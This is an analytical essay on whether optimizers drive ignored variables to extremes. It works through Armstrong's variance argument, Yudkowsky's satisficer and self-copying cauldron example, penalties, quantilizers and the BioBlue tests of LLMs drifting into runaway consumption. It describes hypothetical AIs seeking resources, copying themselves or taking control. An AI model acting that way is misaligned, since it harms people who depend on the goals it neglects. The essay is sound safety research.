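Each further reduction in the standard deviation improves the score, but the gain may be very small. Cutting the standard deviation from 5 to 1 improves the score by 24, cutting it from 1 to 0.1 improves it by 0.99, and cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 improves it by less than 0.01. Suppose spending m on control reduces the variance to 25/(1 + m), and each unit spent lowers the objective by p. The best amount to spend is then 5/√p − 1, which is 4 when p is 1, 49 when p is 0.01, and unlimited when p is zero.

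An AI that pays even a moderate price for its resources would therefore keep some spare stock, as a cautious manager would. It would seek world domination only if it could take control with few resources and its objective ignored almost all the resulting harm to other people. Armstrong's argument is sound for an optimizer that meets both conditions, but it doesn't show that a modest target is as dangerous as an unlimited one for a system with ordinary abilities.

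### Good enough

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about a goal with only two values. In his sorcerer's apprentice example, a machine scores 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water adds nothing to the score. The machine has a 99.9% chance of filling the cauldron, but it can raise this to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron in case one breaks or somebody removes water. The expected score rises by 0.0009, so a strict maximizer takes the more extreme plan.

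Suppose each further round of copies also cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten. The gains are then 0.0009, 0.00009, 0.000009 and so on. If the objective subtracted 0.0001 for each round, the machine would build one round and stop. So a tiny penalty is enough to limit the copies, provided the objective includes one. The machine must also estimate its chance of success very precisely, since a small risk that the copies interfere with each other would cancel the gain.

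One could instead build a satisficer, an agent that looks for a good enough plan rather than the best one. If it accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, then filling the cauldron with four buckets and shutting down qualifies, but Yudkowsky notes that flooding the workshop does too.

As in any problem with ties, the machine's choice of plan depends on how it searches for plans. Yudkowsky worries that a single maximizing step anywhere in that process can determine the choice. For example, a routine that proposes plans might favour those that use the least disk space, and a plan that floods may take less space to store than one that stops. The machine might also build a second machine that maximizes, since that is one way to score above 0.999.

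This argument needs a less powerful optimizer than the one about variance, because it works even if every step ignores tiny differences in the main objective. It also predicts less, since it gives no reason to think flooding is more likely than any other acceptable plan. A satisficer that tries familiar plans first would stop at four buckets. Yudkowsky shows that a satisficer *can* choose an extreme plan, so a designer has to check every stage of the search, including those inside any machine the satisficer builds.

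### How strong must a penalty be?

Penalties put the missing variable into the objective. Suppose the neighbours think that the park, y, should get 4 of the factory's budget of 10, and the rest can go to output, x. The factory now maximizes

x − (c/2)(y − 4)², subject to x + y ≤ 10 and y ≥ 0,

where c is the strength of the penalty. Since the factory spends its whole budget, x is 10 − y. Spending a little more on the park loses output at a rate of 1 and reduces the penalty at a rate of c(4 − y). These are equal when

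y = 4 − 1/c.

| Penalty strength, c | Park, y | Output, x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 3.99 | 6.01 |

At c = 0.25 or below, the penalty is too weak to change what the park gets. Similarly, a small weight on squared acceleration left the sliding brick at full force for much of its trip. No value of c gets the park all the way to 4, because the squared penalty has almost no slope near 4.

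The right penalty strength also depends on how productive the factory is. If the factory makes g units of output from each unit of budget, the park gets 4 − g/c. A designer who chose c = 1 when g was 1 would see the park get 3. If a better machine then raised g to 4, the park would get nothing under the same penalty. This is a worry for AI systems that become more capable after their designers have tuned them, because the penalty would have worked when the weaker system was tested.

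With a penalty on the size of the gap, c|y − 4|, the park instead gets exactly 4 whenever c is above g and nothing whenever c is below g. This penalty is better only if the designer can be sure that c will stay above g, because otherwise the park's budget can drop straight to zero without first shrinking gradually as a warning.

Some variables need almost no penalty. The shade of the factory's paint uses none of the budget, so any positive c fixes it at the preferred shade. The same is true of the waste water if the sewer and the river cost the same. A weak penalty on everything could therefore prevent many careless side effects with little loss to the main objective, but fail to protect things that compete for scarce resources.

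### Holding everything else fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a much stricter rule, which forbids the robot to change any attribute that its proxy leaves out. The proxy is then true utility with the missing attributes set to their starting values. Since those attributes never change, the proxy always equals true utility.

The rule prevents harm but can also prevent improvement. For example, the content-recommendation website might start with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, which uses all its users' attention. If diversity and well-being can't change, its true utility stays at 16. That is better than the 14.1 it falls to without the rule, but below the best possible 20.

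To get closer to 20, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the rule with regular changes to the proxy. At each stage, the person chooses the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity (how much utility a small amount of resources adds) and holds the rest fixed. On the website, the person could first let the robot trade diversity for revenue. The best split is 5 each, which raises utility to 18. Trading well-being for engagement quality then brings every attribute to 5 and utility to 20. They prove that this process always ends at a best state under the model's assumptions, which include diminishing returns in utility.

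At each stage, the person must know how much every attribute matters, and the robot must leave alone everything outside the current pair. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. They describe earlier proposals that limit an AI's overall effect on the world. For instance, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested in 2017 that an AI should receive a large penalty based on how far the likely state of the world differs from what it would have been without the AI.

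That comparison doesn't require a list of everything people care about. But someone must still decide which differences count, because every action moves countless atoms and few of those changes matter. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody knew a formula that matched the intuitive meaning of impact. He added that a strange solution need not have a large impact, so a working penalty would block only some strange solutions.

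### Quantilizers

A quantilizer uses a base distribution, which is a record or model of how people normally act, so its designers don't have to specify which changes count. It ranks possible actions by the objective, keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to how common each is.

Suppose the student's planning app learns from plans written by students. Hours of sleep in these plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rest of each day goes to study. The app has no minimum for sleep and predicts the mark from study alone, so a maximizer would schedule 24 hours of study. A quantilizer picks from the best of the students' own plans, so it cuts sleep only as far as some students already do. Picking from the best tenth gives an average of about 6.2 hours of sleep, and picking from the best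 hundredth gives about 5.3.

If an action has probability ε in the base distribution, a quantilizer picks it with probability at most ε/q, because sampling only from the best fraction q of that distribution multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/q. If one plan in 1,000 relies on a dangerous dose of caffeine pills, a quantilizer with q = 10% recommends such a plan at most 1% of the time. With q = 0.1%, the limit rises to 100% and gives no protection, because all of the best plans could be of this kind.

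The guarantee limits the probability of each action separately, whereas the KL penalty used to train language models limits only an average. In the heavy-tailed example, a KL divergence of about 1 was enough for a model to go from giving a meaningless answer once in a million tries to once in ten. A quantilizer with q = 1% would give that answer at most once in 10,000 tries.

Choosing many actions in a row weakens this protection. Suppose some harm requires five unusual steps, each with a base probability of 1%. People who act normally cause it once in 10 billion attempts. If the quantilizer chooses each step from the best tenth, the chance can rise to one in 100,000. Applying q to whole sequences of actions avoids this, but requires a base distribution over sequences, which is harder to obtain.

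The base distribution also has to be safe and contain good actions. A quantilizer trained on a factory's records would keep polluting the river if the factory always had, and it could never find a method much better than anything in the records. Someone also has to choose whose behaviour counts as normal, just as someone has to decide what the park should get before setting a penalty.

### Do language models keep to a balanced goal?

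These defences assume that the system acts on the objective people write. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models do this when an objective clearly calls for moderation. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in four simple text simulations, with 10 runs per model and 100 steps per run. At every step the model saw its full history, the current state and a separate reward for each goal, and answered with one or two numbers.

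Two of the simulations tested homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. The level changed at random by between −5 and +3 at each step, a fall of 1 on average, and the model could raise it by consuming. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but when the level was more than 10 above or below the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance from the target. At 11 above, it lost 110 points a step. One simulation had a single level to control, and the other had two independent ones.

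At each step of a third simulation, the model split as many as 10 units between two totals, which began at 110 and 120. Rewards grew with the logarithm of each total, and a separate penalty applied if the totals drifted apart. Balancing them for 100 steps would earn about 337 points. Putting everything into the smaller total would earn about 232 and incur about 24,650 in imbalance penalties. The fourth simulated a renewable resource capped at 20 units. Harvesting 5 units a step would keep it full, while emptying it would leave only one unit to harvest at each later step.

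Both models mostly managed a single level. With two levels, they often did well for a while and then drove one far past its target, sometimes neglecting the other. In one case, a model increased its consumption at each step. With the two totals, both models frequently put everything into one. On the renewable resource, GPT-4o mini often harvested too little, while the other model harvested too much without exhausting the resource.

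The models saw a reward for every goal, so these results don't involve an ignored variable. The models also weren't exploiting their objective, because the runaway behaviour lost points. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the failures as resembling a runaway optimizer. That description fits the logs, but it doesn't establish that the models were maximizing anything.

Repetition could produce the same pattern. A model that consumed 3 units to correct a low level, then kept answering 3 because that was its last answer, would raise the level by 2 a step on average. Starting from the target, the level would pass the upper limit after about five steps and keep rising. A model that continued a rising sequence of answers would look like one with a growing appetite.

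A 2026 revision of the *BioBlue* abstract tentatively supports this explanation. It suggests that the models may increasingly follow the pattern of their recent answers instead of the instructions, and leaves open why this happens only with several goals. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long and repetitive tasks, found that language models perform worse when conditioned on their own earlier output, and that using larger models doesn't solve this. Models newer than the two in *BioBlue* might therefore have the same weakness, but that would need a separate test.

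The evidence has other limits. Both models date from 2024, and far stronger ones now exist. Some runs succeeded to the end. In the others, the failures began at different steps and affected different goals, so Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified them partly by reading the logs by hand, which involves judgment. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety* that most of the work came from a nine-day hackathon in early 2025.

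Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the neglect of one goal. If developers add up separate rewards for, say, helpfulness and harmlessness with fixed weights, a model can make up for any loss on one by gaining enough on the other. The researchers propose applying diminishing returns to each reward before adding them, but they didn't train a model this way. Both models did much better when the instructions for the two totals explicitly mentioned the need for balance, though they still sometimes drifted to one side after a good start.

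## Does "extreme" depend on how a variable is measured?

Targets and penalties can keep a variable moderate only if someone can say which values are moderate, and the answer often depends on the units. Suppose the cars on sale get between 10 and 50 miles per gallon. The midpoint is 30. The same cars burn between 2 and 10 gallons per 100 miles, and the midpoint of that range is 6 gallons, or 16.7 miles per gallon. On this scale, the 30-mile-per-gallon car burns 3.3 gallons, which is only a sixth of the way from the most economical car to the least.

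Neither miles per gallon nor gallons per mile gives the true midpoint, but a person who cares about fuel use has a reason to prefer gallons per mile. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a car that gets 12 miles per gallon with one that gets 14 saves 119 gallons, while replacing a 28-mpg car with a 40-mpg car saves 107.

Replacing a variable with its reciprocal can turn a limit at zero into infinity. In Yudkowsky's example, the volume of each smiling face shrinks towards zero, while the number of faces per litre grows without limit. An engineer who minimizes gallons per mile, with zero allowed, has a best solution at zero. If the engineer maximizes miles per gallon instead, the problem has no best solution, because a higher number is always possible. Rockafellar calls a problem well posed if it meets certain conditions that guarantee a best solution, and cautions that whether a problem is well posed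 depends on its formulation, including the choice of decision variables.

Whether an outcome is "arbitrarily bad" also depends on how utility is scaled. In the example of the robot with four attributes, true utility is the sum of the attributes, and it falls without limit. The exponential of that sum ranks every state in the same order, but it starts at 1 and never goes below 0. On this scale, the robot brings the person's utility arbitrarily close to the lower bound of 0, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition fails. The choice between the scales matters only if the size of a difference in utility means something, as it does when people compare gambles.

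Whether a variable is at one of its limits doesn't depend on the scale. If the planning app recorded minutes of sleep, or the square of the hours, sleep would still be at its minimum, because an increasing function keeps values in order. If the app recorded hours awake, that number would be at its maximum. The factory's machine speed of 3 is likewise between its limits on every scale, but it is in the middle of its range only on some scales.

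### Mixing the variables

Changing the scale of one variable leaves the list of variables alone. Changing the list itself does more damage to Russell's claim.

A simple version of the factory divides a budget of 10 between output, x, and the park, y. The objective is x, so it does not depend on y. An accountant might instead record total spending, u = x + y, and park spending, v = y. The objective is then u − v, which depends on both variables. The best plan is the same in both descriptions, with 10 for output and nothing for the park. But Russell's condition, that the objective depends on only k of the n variables, is true in the first description and false in the second.

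The trick also works in the other direction. The planning app, revised to take sleep into account, predicts a mark of t = ab/4 from a hours of study and b hours of sleep. If we describe each plan by t and b, and work out the hours of study from them, the objective is t alone and does not include sleep. The best plan still has 12 hours of sleep, because the 24-hour day requires t ≤ b(24 − b)/4, which allows the largest t when b = 12.

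Near any point where a smooth objective slopes in some direction, the objective's value can serve as one of the coordinates, and the objective then depends on that coordinate alone. This fails where the objective is flat in every direction, such as at a peak. A coordinate must be able to go both up and down, and from a peak the objective can only go down. Such points are exceptional in the sense that, by Sard's theorem, the scores at which they occur have a total length of zero on the number line if the objective is smooth enough.

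So counting the variables that an objective ignores means little until we fix the list of variables. Whether a solution is at a corner also depends on which variables we choose. The baker's plan of three trays of bread and one of cake has neither product at a limit, but if the baker recorded oven hours and packets of butter instead, both would be at their maximum.

The factory's plan can stop looking like a corner in the same way. Suppose the accountant records p = x + 2y and q = x + 3y. When the factory spends everything on output, p and q are both 10. Since p can range from 0 to 20 and q from 0 to 30, neither is at a limit. The park still gets nothing, but seeing this requires subtracting p from q, which gives y.

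### Putting any solution on a boundary

A standard technique in optimization, the epigraph form, rewrites any problem so that its objective is linear. It adds a variable, t, and maximizes t subject to the rule that t can't exceed the original objective.

For the baker whose prices fall as the shop fills up, the problem becomes to maximize t subject to

t ≤ x(4 − x) + y(2 − y)

and the limits on oven time and butter. The best plan is still two trays of bread and one of cake, and t is 5. In the original form, no constraint binds. In the new form, the rule for t binds, because otherwise t could rise. The solution is therefore on the boundary of the new feasible set. It is even a vertex, since it doesn't lie between two other feasible points. The new objective also ignores both bread and cake.

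Rockafellar uses the technique to fit a straight line to data so that the largest error is as small as possible. That objective has kinks, which make calculus hard to apply. Adding a variable that must be at least as large as every error removes the kinks and makes the problem easier to solve, without changing the best line.

Adding one variable can put any best solution on a boundary, so we learn little from knowing that a solution is on one. It is more useful to know which constraint binds and whether it involves something people care about. We learn nothing about the bakery from the rule for t, but a binding limit on oven time would mean that the oven is scarce.

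When there are many variables, finding one near a limit is weak evidence that an optimizer pushed it there. If you pick 100 numbers at random between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one is within 0.01 of an end is 87%, even though the chance for any particular number is only 2%.

### Three ways to define "extreme"

The simplest definition starts with a list of things people care about, such as the student's sleep, and calls a value extreme if it is at the limit of its range. Changing the scale doesn't affect which values count as extreme, but a value at a limit isn't always bad. A student who does no exercise the day before an exam is at the lower limit for exercise and will probably be fine.

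Under another definition, a value is extreme if it is outside the range people have seen so far. Armstrong comes close to this in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, where he interprets Russell's sentence as being about unusual values that we wouldn't encounter "naturally". By this definition, the very low variance in his widget example is extreme because it is unusual, whether or not it is at a limit.

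*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, gives a reason to care about unfamiliar values of a variable by connecting them with extremal Goodhart. This is a form of Goodhart's law in which a proxy that works in ordinary conditions fails when optimization leads to extraordinary ones. The system's behaviour can change sharply, often with little warning. The paper adds that human judgement couldn't be trusted in such conditions either, so copying human values perfectly wouldn't solve the problem.

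When there are many variables, though, almost every situation is unfamiliar in some respect. Suppose a town has recorded 100 unrelated quantities a day for 99 days. If nothing about the town has changed, each quantity has a 2% chance of setting a new high or low on day 100, and the chance of at least one record is 87%.

A stricter test is whether a new point is inside the convex hull of the old ones, the smallest region that contains them and every point between them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than 100 dimensions, a new sample is almost never inside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that in high dimensions most of an object's mass is near its boundary. Points on a circle show the effect in two dimensions, because none of them is inside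 the convex hull of the others.

A point can be outside the hull and still be close to it. According to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, are outside the hull of the training images but much closer to it than images with random pixels would be.

The hull also depends on the scale used for each variable. Suppose a builder has made two square rooms with sides of 1 and 3 metres, and so areas of 1 and 9 square metres. A square room with sides of 2 metres has an area of 4. If rooms are described by side and area, the new room is outside the hull, because the only point in the hull with a side of 2 metres has an area of 5. If they are described by side and the square root of the area, the new room is inside the hull, halfway between the other two.

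The third definition compares a value with a reference distribution, such as the plans that students normally make. If hours of sleep follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, about 2.3% of students sleep six hours or less. This percentage stays the same if we measure sleep in minutes or count hours awake instead. The guarantee for a quantilizer also holds when actions are relabelled, since it compares the probabilities of the same action under two policies.

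Probability density, which measures how thickly values are packed together, depends on how a variable is measured. Suppose cars are spread evenly between 10 and 50 miles per gallon, so that no value looks unusual. If fuel use is measured in gallons per 100 miles instead, the density is 25 times lower for the least efficient cars than for the most efficient, and the 10-mpg car looks like an outlier. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues that because of this, even a perfect model of the density can fail to find the unusual cases. It recommends using prior knowledge about what counts as unusual.

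Results about heavy tails also depend on the scale of the reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) finds that the tails matter even when the error in a proxy isn't independent of the goal. If the chance of a score above s is 1/s³, the scores are heavy-tailed, but their logarithms are light-tailed, because the chance that a logarithm exceeds z is e⁻³ᶻ. Unlike changing the units for sleep, taking the logarithm can change what the optimizer does, because the answers with the highest average score needn't have the highest average logarithm.

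### Does nearly every choice become extreme?

According to the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, once an AI is superintelligent, "practically every choice becomes extreme", because it has options that no human or AI has had before. The supplement uses food as an analogy, since almost everything people in a technological civilization can eat is extreme compared with what their ancestors had.

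"Extreme" here means outside the range seen so far. The claim is plausible in that sense, but the standard is easy to meet. Frozen peas and pasteurized milk are outside the range of our ancestors' diets, just as ice cream is. Showing that a choice is unprecedented doesn't show that it is harmful, or that any particular thing people care about has moved far.

A simple model separates these questions. Suppose an optimizer picks the highest-scoring of N options, and the scores and an ignored variable both follow bell curves. Measured in standard deviations, the ignored variable's average shift equals the score's average shift times the correlation between the two. The table gives these averages.

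| Number of options | Score of the chosen option | Ignored variable, correlation 0.1 | Ignored variable, correlation 0.5 | Ignored variable, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.49 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The best of a million options has a one-in-a-million score, but a variable whose correlation with the score is 0.1 moves by only half a standard deviation on average, which would be hard to notice. An uncorrelated variable doesn't move at all on average. More options push an ignored variable far out only if it is closely related to the score.

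The model assumes that all options come from the same source. The supplement argues in part that a superintelligent AI would invent new kinds of options, and then we couldn't use any past distribution to predict how far the ignored variables might move. This is a good reason to worry, and it supports the supplement's case against relying on good behaviour in ordinary situations.

The supplement then puts the point "more technically" and cites the linear programming theorem. This changes the meaning of "extreme" from unfamiliar to being at the edge of what the constraints allow. A value can be extreme in one sense but not the other. Suppose a student's alarm clock has always limited sleep to eight hours. The revised app then recommends eight hours, which is at the limit but entirely familiar, for a mark of 32. Without the alarm, it recommends 12 hours, for a mark of 36. The student has never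 slept that long, but 12 hours is now between the limits.

### Versions that survive

Russell's sentence isn't true in general of the variables in an objective, because the same objective can ignore sleep in one description and include it in another. The claim that a best solution is on a boundary holds in general only because any problem can be rewritten in epigraph form, which makes the claim true.

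The claim still holds when it is about a particular thing in the world. The park gets nothing whether the factory's accounts list x and y, u and v, or p and q. Russell comes close to this point when he writes that the result may be highly undesirable if one of the variables is something people care about, because people's concerns then determine which variables to consider, a choice the mathematics leaves open.

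Changing the variables also preserves the reason the park gets nothing, which is that its net gain is −1. With x and y as the variables, this loss comes entirely from the budget the park uses. With u and v, it comes entirely from the objective, u − v. The budget limits only u, so raising v while keeping u fixed lowers the objective by 1 and uses no extra budget, for a net gain of −1 − 0 = −1. The two totals match because the net gain from output is zero at the best plan.

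For the same reason, if we fix the park's budget at several levels and find the highest output at each, the answers don't depend on which variables describe the rest of the plan. Adding the park to the objective as a variable doesn't necessarily protect its budget, since u − v includes that budget and the factory still cuts it to zero.
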